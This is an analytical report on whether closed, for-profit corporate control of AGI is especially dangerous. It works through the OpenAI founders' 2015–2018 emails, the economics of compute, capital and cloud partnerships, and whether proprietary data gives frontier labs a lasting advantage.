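# Large firms, small labs and the race to AGI: is closed, for-profit control especially dangerous?

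## Where the argument came from and what it claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though authors set the threshold differently. Several companies are trying to build it. An old worry is that a large company, working in secret and for profit, might get so far ahead of everyone else that its owners would hold more power than anyone should. This worry was one reason for founding OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and critics have since raised it about OpenAI itself.

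In this report, the frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. Compute is the hardware and processing that developers use to train and run them. Training produces a very long list of learned numbers, called the weights, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access as a service, if at all. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though its training data and code may still be secret. Google, Meta and Microsoft entered the race as incumbents, with established profits, data and computing capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic are no longer small, but the report calls them small labs because they started without large revenues, user bases or data centres of their own.

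### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The year before, Google had bought DeepMind, a London lab that openly pursued AGI. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation, without asking why another builder would be better, which Altman had not explained. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public through a lawsuit between the two men and through OpenAI's own posts.

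A month later Altman proposed the first concrete plan to prevent a few people from controlling AGI. The new lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he described as the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. But where it was not obvious what that required, five unelected men would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to all of it.

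In December the founders included the worry about concentrated power in their public case. In his draft of the opening paragraphs, sent on 8 December, Musk wanted the power of digital intelligence "not overly concentrated". An hour later Altman sent back a version saying that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". In the press release of 11 December, which Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced*, this became "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", wording that also appears in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The word "safely" allowed the lab to hold some things back. Altman had already proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and by January 2016 the founders were telling one another that the lab would have to become less open as AI got closer.

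OpenAI changed its promise again on a mission page probably from the second half of 2017 (it gives the full-time staff as 60), where it undertook to spread the *benefits* of AGI as widely and evenly as possible. This is a different promise because a single owner could share out the proceeds of AGI very fairly and still decide everything.

These texts were also advertising. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and the lab was competing with Google for recruits at the time. But the private messages suggest that the fear was real. In February 2016, during an exchange about salaries, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A month later, a fact checker for *Wired* asked whether putting the most sophisticated AI in as many hands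 as possible was humanity's best protection against a malicious one in private hands. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted a reply saying that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check, a mechanism missing from the earlier messages. He added that he would not claim to have all the answers.

### The dispute of September 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders expected to need far more money for compute than they thought a nonprofit could raise, and they were negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. In July Brockman sketched a path in which the organization would be a research nonprofit until the end of that year, a for-profit from 2018, and then a government project at a date he marked with question marks.

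The talks broke down over control. On 28 August, Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between the two sides, sent Musk notes on what Brockman and a fellow co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, wanted. Their non-negotiable demand was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI if the company created it. They would accept concentrated power for the first two or three years, provided it was certain to end.

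Musk set out his terms on 13 September. His investment round would appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve and more likely sixteen members. At sixteen, he would have a quarter of the influence, and if everyone else truly opposed him, he thought he should probably lose. But each new director needed the consent of all but one of the existing directors. Once Musk had filled his four seats, his appointees could have blocked every addition and kept their four-to-three majority. The other founders could have blocked additions too, but doing so would have left that majority in place. Neither Sutskever nor Brockman made this point in the published messages, though it fits their objection closely.

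Two days later Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation as the proposed vehicle. The directors of this kind of for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

Sutskever and Brockman replied on 20 September under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, and therefore thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they had learned during the negotiation how much absolute control mattered to him. They expected him to keep that control once the company was making real progress, whatever he intended at the time.

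Sutskever and Brockman took an argument about Google, one of the largest companies in the world, and applied it almost unchanged to a lab of about 55 people and its best-known backer. They were alarmed that one person could control AGI with nobody able to overrule them. None of that reasoning depends on Google's size, secrecy or profits.

Profit comes up twice elsewhere in the email. The two men disliked the idea of buying the chip start-up Cerebras through Musk's car company, Tesla, because Tesla's duty to maximise its shareholders' return was "not aligned with OpenAI's mission". They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their own decisions, which was why they had not pressed the question of control earlier. This admission is the better evidence, because it counts against them and describes something that had already happened. They also asked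 Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* put that passage first.

Musk called the email the final straw and wrote that the founders could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. They kept it a nonprofit for a while, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

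Most of this story reached the public through OpenAI, which published the messages in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) while it was fighting Musk's lawsuit over its later turn towards profit. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* described the post as an attempt to show the company's side, so the choice of messages deserves some suspicion. The 20 September email is better supported, because Tech Emails, an online archive, lists it with the other correspondence from *Musk v. Altman*. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported in May 2026 that Musk had lost. The verdict settled a dispute about OpenAI's conduct and has little bearing on whether the founders' fear was sound.

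Google does not have a clear lead over its rivals. In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on a composite measure of capability, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports the same top two on an index from the research group Epoch AI. But on Arena, where users vote between models without knowing which is which, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) had Gemini 4 Carbon first and Fable 5.2 seventh. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, gives access to capital as much weight as models and sees only Anthropic and Google as still in the race. All three companies are for-profit and keep their best models closed, and Anthropic and OpenAI began as small labs.

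### The five premises

The founders never set their argument out in order. With the parts that later critics have added, it has five premises.

1. Progress at the frontier depends on compute, capital and data, and large firms have far more of these than anyone else.
2. That advantage becomes a lead which rivals cannot close.
3. Whoever holds such a lead could dominate everyone else.
4. A closed developer works in secret, which removes the checks that outsiders could otherwise apply.
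5. An owner in search of profit would use the lead worse than other owners would.

The conclusion is that a closed, for-profit developer with large resources would be an especially dangerous holder of AGI.

A firm with more resources will probably be ahead, but its rivals may catch up soon afterwards. How long the lead lasts depends on the lag, the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. Followers can shorten the lag by reading what the leader publishes, hiring its staff, or using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The second premise holds only if these methods fail or the leader advances too quickly for followers to catch up by using them.

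Even a permanent lag might not matter much. If a rival is always six months behind, the danger depends on what the leader can do with a six-month lead. The third premise therefore needs a stronger notion, which people who write about AI risk call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chose to. A holder can have this advantage without intending to use it. Sutskever and Brockman put their complaint to Musk in the same conditional form, so his good intentions did not answer it.

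Each of these three premises depends on the one before it, so their probabilities multiply. If someone gives the first an even chance, and each of the next two an even chance if the one before it holds, the chance that all three hold is one in eight. A weaker conclusion could still hold if one of the premises failed. A firm that never dominates anyone might still charge monopoly prices or have too much influence over legislation, but those are familiar problems with large companies, not what the founders feared.

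Secrecy and profit matter to the argument mainly because they affect what whoever holds the lead would do with it. Profit doesn't make the lead any larger, though secrecy may extend it a little by making it harder to copy. Secrecy also comes in degrees. Outsiders can at least test a closed model that is on sale by using it, but they can't test one during internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company before release or without releasing it at all. It is easy to show that profit gives an owner some bad incentives, but the fifth premise is the stronger claim that those incentives are worse than the ones other owners would have.

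### Especially dangerous compared with what?

To call closed, for-profit control "especially" dangerous is to compare it with alternatives, and the emails and public statements describe four. Altman proposed a nonprofit, and Brockman expected a government project in the end. The 2015 announcement pointed towards wide distribution, which today would mean releasing the weights. Brockman's answer to *Wired* relied on there being many developers of about equal strength.

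The reasoning about power applies equally if a nonprofit or a state project holds the lead instead of a company. Ownership doesn't change which model a data centre can train or how far behind rivals are, and a ministry with a decisive strategic advantage could dominate its rivals as thoroughly as a company could. The first three premises therefore imply that AGI controlled by a single organization is dangerous, but not that control by a company is more dangerous.

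Large firms have the data centres and most nonprofits do not, so the first premise does make a firm the more likely winner. That is a good reason to worry about firms first, but "especially dangerous" is a claim about how bad an owner would be, not how likely it is to win. A state, for example, might be less likely than a company to get a decisive lead but more dangerous if it did.

Only secrecy and profit still distinguish a closed firm from the other owners, and neither is unique to firms. A military project could easily be more secretive than any company. The nonprofit in Altman's 2015 plan would have withheld dangerous technology unless its board consented to its release. Seeking profit does not require secrecy either. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, highest among those with released weights. Because secrecy and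 profit can occur separately, each has to be tested separately.

The 2017 dispute gives a first, small piece of evidence about whether nonprofit status prevents one person from taking control. By OpenAI's own account, its leaders nearly accepted Musk's terms, which would have moved the work into a company he initially controlled. Altman's resistance and the second thoughts of two men prevented this, not the nonprofit form. The two had been ready, in their own words, to sweep the question of long-term control "under the rug".

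Open release and competition call for a different comparison because they challenge the second premise directly: if either works, nobody holds the lead. Whether the result is safer than one closed firm depends on what happens when many people hold powerful AI at once, and has little to do with the firm's motives. In his reply to *Wired*, Brockman assumed the favourable case, in which the many restrain a single bad actor before he does serious harm.

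## Whether compute and capital keep small labs from the frontier

The premise about resources is the easiest of the five to check against events, because OpenAI's founders wrote down how they expected to fare against Google's money and computers. They were pessimistic from the start. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that in November 2015 Musk pushed for a public commitment of $1 billion, arguing that $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day he told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

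### A large bill before the first customer

A developer pays for training before it has anything to sell, and the bill is the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. Serving one more user costs little by comparison. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, treats this as a possible source of increasing returns to scale, meaning that the cost per user falls as the firm grows. Suppose a training run costs $5 billion. A firm with 500 million paying users has to recover $10 from each, while a firm with 10 million has to recover $500. The larger firm can charge less, or charge the same and spend the difference on a bigger training run next time.

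Owning a cloud platform is a further advantage. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a company with one can reserve scarce processors for its own models, spread the fixed cost over many services, give credits to other developers and build its model into software that people already use. Such a company can also afford a disappointing training run. Nobody knows what a model will be worth until after training, and a loss that gives Google a bad quarter might put a start-up out of business.

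Training runs have become very expensive. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in an April 2024 interview that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the figure to move towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites the interview in a footnote. The higher figures were a forecast by the head of a company that had to raise the money.

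This spending makes sense only because performance rises with compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, found that a language model's error in predicting text is roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and twice the compute cuts it by about 3%. These percentages understate the benefit, because a small drop in error can bring a large gain in useful ability. Still, a rival with half the compute is not far behind on this curve and could plausibly make up the difference with a better training method, while one with a hundredth of the compute would have serious difficulty competing.

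Serving users has also become more expensive than the textbook version assumes. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives a cost of $26.54 per task on its index, at list prices, and a running time of 44 minutes. Prices for a fixed level of ability fall fast. Artificial Analysis found, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the company's previous flagship at about 15% of the cost per task. But the best model at any moment can need a lot of computing to answer a single request, which gives data centre owners an advantage in serving models as well as in training them.

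### Six hundred GPUs against a hundred thousand

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people, and that large clusters of machines were well worth having but mattered less. His argument had changed by June 2017.

In his update of 12 June 2017, Sutskever distinguished between using a cluster to run many experiments at once and using it to run one big experiment quickly. He put 95% of progress down to the second. Previously, he wrote, nobody could speed up a single large experiment by adding machines. Google's cluster let it run more experiments than a university could, but this was not a great advantage, and academic labs could compete. Then several groups worked out how to combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) to run an experiment a hundred times bigger in about the same time. He estimated that the smallest cluster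 a lab needed to stay competitive had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

A month later he explained that the speed mattered because breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If a run takes longer, researchers can't keep everything in their heads and improve on it, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. Hardware therefore limits which ideas anyone can try. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, while he estimated that Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI groups, had around 100,000 and Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000.

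He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, for at most $12 million in hardware. That is about $2,700 for each extra GPU. At that price, OpenAI would have needed about $270 million to match Google Brain, assuming Google bought no more in the meantime.

Sutskever had worked at Google, but these were still estimates in an email asking for money. Other forecasts in it were badly wrong, such as that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. His point about universities has held up better. According to figures Marciniak cites from Stanford's AI institute, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024, up from 60% the year before. Marciniak also describes Ahmed and Wahed's study of 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences, which found that large technology firms and elite universities increased their presence as deep learning spread, while lower-ranked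 universities lost ground. Ahmed and Wahed named unequal access to compute as an important cause. The elite universities' gain counts slightly against Sutskever's point, though writing a conference paper takes far less computing than training a frontier model.

Sutskever proposed that OpenAI "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and thought that exclusive access to Cerebras's chips, if they worked, would put it far ahead of everyone. OpenAI had launched less than two years earlier to keep one company from getting too far ahead, and now it was planning to get that far ahead itself. Sutskever also had reason to believe that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. Amodei later gave $10 billion as the top of his range for a single model.

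### The forecast that Google would win

On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, sent Musk a count of the papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had 83, and the strongest universities had between 20 and 30 each. Within an hour Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that the company was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that without immediate and dramatic action everyone except Google would be irrelevant.

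Karpathy gave the reasoning that night. DeepMind's running costs in 2016 were about $250 million, excluding compute, and he guessed that they had since doubled. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had made about $20 billion in profit that year, so it could fund DeepMind even if the lab never earned anything. The core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, so progress came from scale. A small lab that published its ideas might even make things worse, because Google could copy them almost at once and run them on more machines.

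He considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. He thought this would probably attract a lot of investment, but building a product would take a long time and pull people away from research, and the investors might push in the wrong direction. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla and fund the research from car sales. He could see nothing else with the potential to reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade".

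Musk was right that a lack of capital could keep OpenAI from the frontier. In December 2018 he put its chance of being relevant beside Google at 0%, "Not 1%", without a dramatic change in execution and resources. He thought several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that the lab needed billions a year, immediately.

Both men had an interest in the answer, since Musk ran Tesla and Karpathy worked there. Brockman had replied to Musk on the same evening in January, and his information turned out to matter more than the theory. He wrote that the people he and Sutskever had been talking to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

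Karpathy's decade runs until January 2028, but his forecast has already failed on capability, since Google isn't leaving the other labs behind on either of two recent tests. When Artificial Analysis launched the current version of its index on 27 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50 points, against 58 for the leader. By mid-November, Google's best model had 60, against 62 for OpenAI's and 65 for Anthropic's. Meta, whose lab Sutskever had ranked second to Google Brain in GPUs, was far behind with 44 for Muse Wonder, though Artificial Analysis had not scored the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Other tests rank the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, and found Google's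 newer Gemini 4 Neon much improved but overrated.

The evidence on capital is more mixed. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market debut on 19 November, the most any company had ever raised in an initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the close, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) valued it at $1.3 trillion at the same share price of about $97. These valuations imply about 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares, so the outlets probably counted different shares. On either valuation, Anthropic sold only 5 to 7% of the company. It is also worth far more than the $800 billion company whose scale Karpathy had thought nearly unreachable.

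But wealth alone doesn't put a company's models at the top. Microsoft was worth $3.8 trillion when Anthropic went public, according to ABC News, more than twice Anthropic's value on either estimate. Yet none of Microsoft's own models was among the top four in mid-November, nor were any from Amazon or Meta. Part of the reason may be that a company's value doesn't measure what it puts into its own models, and that Microsoft and Amazon also use their data centres to serve OpenAI and Anthropic.

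Musk was right that OpenAI needed billions, and his 0% estimate applied only if its resources stayed the same. They began to change three months later, in March 2019, when OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake. Altman told Musk that month that talks on a multi-billion-dollar investment were under way. Musk and Karpathy had wrongly assumed that the money had to come from the profits of an existing business, but investors were willing to provide it in return for a share of possible future profits.

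Small labs are more fragile than their rankings suggest. Marciniak notes that AI chips lose their value quickly, so Google's 100,000 GPUs could not protect its lead for long. Every company has to buy new chips every few years to keep up. Much of the present investment comes from profitable companies with cash flows large enough to keep buying through a slump. A lab that depends on investors might have to stop if their expectations fell. After the internet boom ended, American telecommunications companies cut their capital spending from $121 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002, and many of the smaller ones failed.

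### Why a rich firm may hold back, and why it may buy in

Karpathy compared what Google could pay with what OpenAI could pay. He left out how much each of them stood to gain.

In a hypothetical example, an incumbent earns 100 a year from its present business and would earn 120 with a new technology. If an entrant got the technology instead, the incumbent's profit would fall to 40 and the entrant would earn 50.

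Suppose the incumbent expects no entrant. Innovation is then worth only 120 − 100 = 20 to it, because the new product mostly replaces profits it already makes. An entrant has no existing profits to lose, so it would gain the full 50. Economists call this the replacement effect, after an argument Kenneth Arrow published in 1962. It implies that a monopolist facing no threat of entry has less reason to innovate than an outsider with much less money.

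Now suppose that an entrant is certain to get the technology if the incumbent does nothing. Doing nothing would leave the incumbent with 40, so innovation is worth 120 − 40 = 80 to it, more than the 50 it is worth to the entrant. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analysed this case in 1982 and called it pre-emption. The incumbent will outbid the entrant whenever a single firm would earn more than two rivals would earn together. Here the single firm would earn 120, and the two rivals would earn 40 + 50 = 90.

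Real firms are usually somewhere in the middle. If the incumbent puts the probability of a successful entrant at p, doing nothing is worth 40p + 100(1 − p) to it, and the gain from innovating is 20 + 60p. This exceeds the entrant's gain of 50 only when p is greater than one half, so an incumbent will try less hard than its challengers unless it thinks one of them will probably succeed.

Google's behaviour fits the pattern. It had by far the most hardware in 2017 and a very profitable search business to protect, yet OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Google released its own chatbot the following year. According to FTC staff, by May 2024 Google was putting AI-written answers at the top of its search results and starting to sell advertising beside them. The delay doesn't confirm the pattern, because caution about embarrassing errors could explain it just as well.

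Pre-emption also applies less well to this industry because Gilbert and Newbery assumed that if the incumbent gets the technology, the entrant does not, as with a patent. Nobody holds a patent on large language models in general, and Google can't stop Anthropic from having a model by building its own. If both firms end up with the technology and the incumbent then earns, say, 55, building it was worth 55 − 40 = 15 to the incumbent instead of 80.

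The incumbent can collect the larger sum only by shutting the entrant out or buying it. The two would earn a combined 90 as separate firms and 120 as one, so any purchase price between 50 and 80 would leave both better off. Competition authorities would probably resist the outright purchase of a leading lab. A large stake, combined with a long contract to supply the lab with computing power, gives the incumbent some of the same benefit with less legal trouble.

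### The incumbents' money and chips

That is close to what happened, so defenders of the first premise can fairly reply that small labs reached the frontier only by taking incumbents' money and using their chips.

OpenAI depended on large firms for computing from early on. In September 2016, when the lab was nine months old, Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million, provided OpenAI tried out Microsoft's tools and "evangelized" them. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, and within days Microsoft had dropped the promotional duties and agreed that either side could end the deal at any time. By December 2018 OpenAI was using Google's computers, and Altman was working on a deal to move to Microsoft's.

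Microsoft's later investment in OpenAI was the largest of three partnerships that FTC staff examined using the agency's power to demand companies' internal documents. The sums below are those publicly reported by January 2025.

| Partnership | Investment in the lab | The lab's promised spending on its partner's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
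| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Google had put $2.55 billion into Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend more than that on Google's cloud. The staff call this circular spending. One cloud company noted internally that its risk was low because it could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

The partnerships involved more than money. According to press reports, Amazon and Google received non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's profits up to a reported $92 billion. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. It had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019, and by 2020 it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use. At least one partnership, which the staff don't name, barred the lab from releasing a new model on its own service before launching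 it on its partner's cloud.

The cloud companies also got a close look at their partners' work. The FTC noted when it released the study that all three build their own models. One described its partnership as a "bridge" to use until its own model could compete, and at least one planned to distill its partner's models, with permission, by training its own on their outputs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he added.

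The FTC staff took no position on whether anyone had broken the law and did not offer a formal economic analysis. Their documents stop in September 2024, so the contracts may have changed since. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, went further, saying in an FTC press statement that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Two of her fellow commissioners agreed with the report only in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The British competition authority opened merger inquiries into both of Anthropic's partnerships and later closed them.

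The reply is largely right about how the labs got their computing. At least one of the companies wrote in internal documents that only a few developers could go beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way for them to get enough compute. But this doesn't support Musk's forecast that Google would leave everyone else behind. Microsoft and Amazon also had data centres and obvious reasons not to let Google have AI to itself. Google even helped fund one of its strongest competitors. A small lab needed support from only one of several rich companies, and Anthropic got it from two that compete with each other. If a single firm had owned all the large data centres, Musk might well have been right.

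Anthropic's share sale has made it slightly less dependent on large technology firms. The sale raised more than three times the combined $24.3 billion of the three partnerships, and the money came from the stock market. Anthropic still has to spend a lot of it on other companies' chips. Investors were also buying into a company that already had the top-ranked model, so the sale is poor evidence that a new lab could raise such sums without first going to Amazon or Google.

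The partnerships make the rankings less reassuring for anyone worried about concentrated power. Anthropic and OpenAI may have the best models, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft have supplied them with computing, own stakes in them and also compete with them. Marciniak argues that this combination is dangerous even if it creates no conventional monopoly, because the firms that control the infrastructure can decide who enters the market and on what terms.

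### Labs that came later

No company founded after Anthropic, which dates from 2021, has a model near the top of the Artificial Analysis list. Several start-ups that followed soon afterwards became independent in name only. Within about five months in 2024, Microsoft hired the leading people from Inflection, Amazon hired those from Adept, and Google hired those from Character.AI. Each firm paid to license the start-up's technology but did not buy the company. Some of the start-ups' former heads then held senior AI jobs at the firms they had set out to challenge.

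Labs founded since 2023 have had mixed results. Musk started xAI and later folded it into SpaceX, his rocket company, which raised $75 billion on the stock market in June 2026. Karpathy had proposed much the same arrangement for OpenAI in 2018, but with a car company. The move has not put xAI among the top four labs. The French lab Mistral made a deal with Microsoft. The most surprising case is Moonshot, a Chinese lab founded in 2023 that has far less compute than the American giants. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in late October, 12 points behind the leader and 2 ahead of the score Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder.

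## Whether proprietary data gives a lasting advantage

Anyone with enough money can buy chips, but companies seldom sell their records of what users do. Data might therefore protect an incumbent even if investors fund all the compute its challengers want.

The argument that proprietary data gives a lasting advantage usually rests on a feedback loop in which users produce data, the data improves the product, and the better product draws more users. Zeytoon-Nejad thinks learning from use could significantly strengthen the firms that already have the best AI.

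Internet search is the clearest example of a product whose use generates data that improves it. In *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), the US government's antitrust case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta described how Google learns from queries and clicks at every stage, from choosing which web pages to collect to ranking the results. Google receives nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined. In one week's sample of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Microsoft's Bing, 93% were entered only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. When a phrase is new to Bing, Microsoft has no earlier clicks to learn from.

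A data feedback loop gives a firm a lasting advantage only under three conditions. First, more data must keep improving the product, because otherwise a smaller rival will eventually collect enough. Second, rivals must be unable to buy or generate a substitute. Third, what the firm learns from one user must help it serve others. If a chatbot remembers a customer's projects, that customer will find it harder to leave, but the memory gives other people no new reason to join.

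Search meets all three fairly well, but it is much less clear that AI models do.

### What ten times the data is worth

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, measured how much extra text helps a language model. The group trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula to the models' errors in predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one:

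$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

L is the error, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the error that no model could remove, since nobody's next word is fully predictable. The last term is the error caused by limited data. Multiplying D by ten multiplies this term by 10^(−0.28), or about 0.52, which cuts it by about 48%. Another tenfold increase cuts the remainder by about 48% again, so each step takes ten times as much data as the one before and removes about half as much error.

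More data has a much smaller effect on the total error. Chinchilla, the model that the group built using these results, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it an error of 1.94, of which 0.16 comes from limited data. Ten times as much text would lower the total by 4%, to 1.86, and a hundred times as much would lower it to 1.82. At Chinchilla's size, 1% more text reduces the error by only about 0.02%. If user data behaved like this text, the loop could sustain its own growth only if such a small improvement attracted enough users to supply another 1% of data.

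The exponent is less certain than it looks. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found a more precise value of 0.2849 in the original paper's source files, and with that value ten times the data would still cut the data term by 48%. But it also found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. Its own fit, to 240 results read off a published graph, has an exponent of 0.3658, so ten times the data would cut the term by 57%. This doesn't make data more valuable, because the term is smaller in the new fit. For a model like Chinchilla, ten times the text would lower the total error by only about 2%. Researchers still widely use the fitting method, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

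As with compute, a small drop in error can make a large difference in use. These figures also apply only to adding more text of roughly the same mix. Chinchilla's training text came from web pages (55%), books (30%), news (10%), and code and Wikipedia (5%), with no search logs or private messages. A company with an unfamiliar kind of data might see large gains at first, because its models have learned so little from that kind of data. Training the same model on ten times as much text takes about ten times as much computing, so extra data is of little use to a firm that can't afford to process it.

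Amazon's sales forecasts show a similar pattern with data that only the company had. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) tested whether forecasts improved with a longer sales history for each product and with more products in a category. In theory, errors should shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so halving them takes four times as much. They found that a longer history helped, but by less and less, while adding products made almost no difference. Sales of one product evidently taught Amazon little about demand for another. The forecasts also improved for reasons unrelated to the quantity of data, and an earlier version of the paper (Bajari and colleagues, 2018) attributed this to new models and better technology.

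### Agents that learn from their own work

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that the diminishing returns that Bajari and colleagues found may not apply to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent leaves a record of what it tried and what happened, which its owner can use for training. Hadfield and Koh write that agents keep improving with more data even where a human would have stopped learning, and that a firm can copy each improvement to all its other agents. Costs would then fall as the firm grew, and the industry would tend to become concentrated.

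The argument about copying is clearly right. A developer can install the same weights on every machine it has, whereas an experienced employee can't pass on everything she knows. This makes small improvements more valuable to a big firm. If better training saves one cent per task, a firm whose agents do a million tasks a day gains $10,000 a day, and one whose agents do ten thousand gains $100. The large firm might therefore rationally keep paying for data long after the small one has stopped.

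The claim about continual improvement is weaker. Hadfield and Koh make it in part of one paragraph in a survey of open questions for economists, and they offer no measurements. It is also compatible with diminishing returns. In Hoffmann's formula, more data always helps, but a rival with a tenth as much is only slightly behind. Agents would be different only if the millionth record improved a model nearly as much as the thousandth. That might be true of rare and difficult cases, which a firm with more customers would see more often, as Google does with unusual queries. It seems unlikely for the routine tasks that presumably make up most of the records.

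### The firms that had the most data

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google had its search logs and Meta had two decades of posts and messages. OpenAI had no comparable user base, but it had found a cheap substitute for that data. Ouyang and colleagues at the company reported in 2022 that they had hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and had trained GPT-3 on the results. People preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original, which had 175 billion.

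Google's search logs have been of limited use in building a chatbot. Judge Mehta found that Google does not use its click and query data in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training its Gemini models. The company considered using the data there but decided that the benefit did not justify it. Google does train Gemini further for use in search, but Mehta saw little evidence that this training used user data, and none that the data made Google's AI products better than others.

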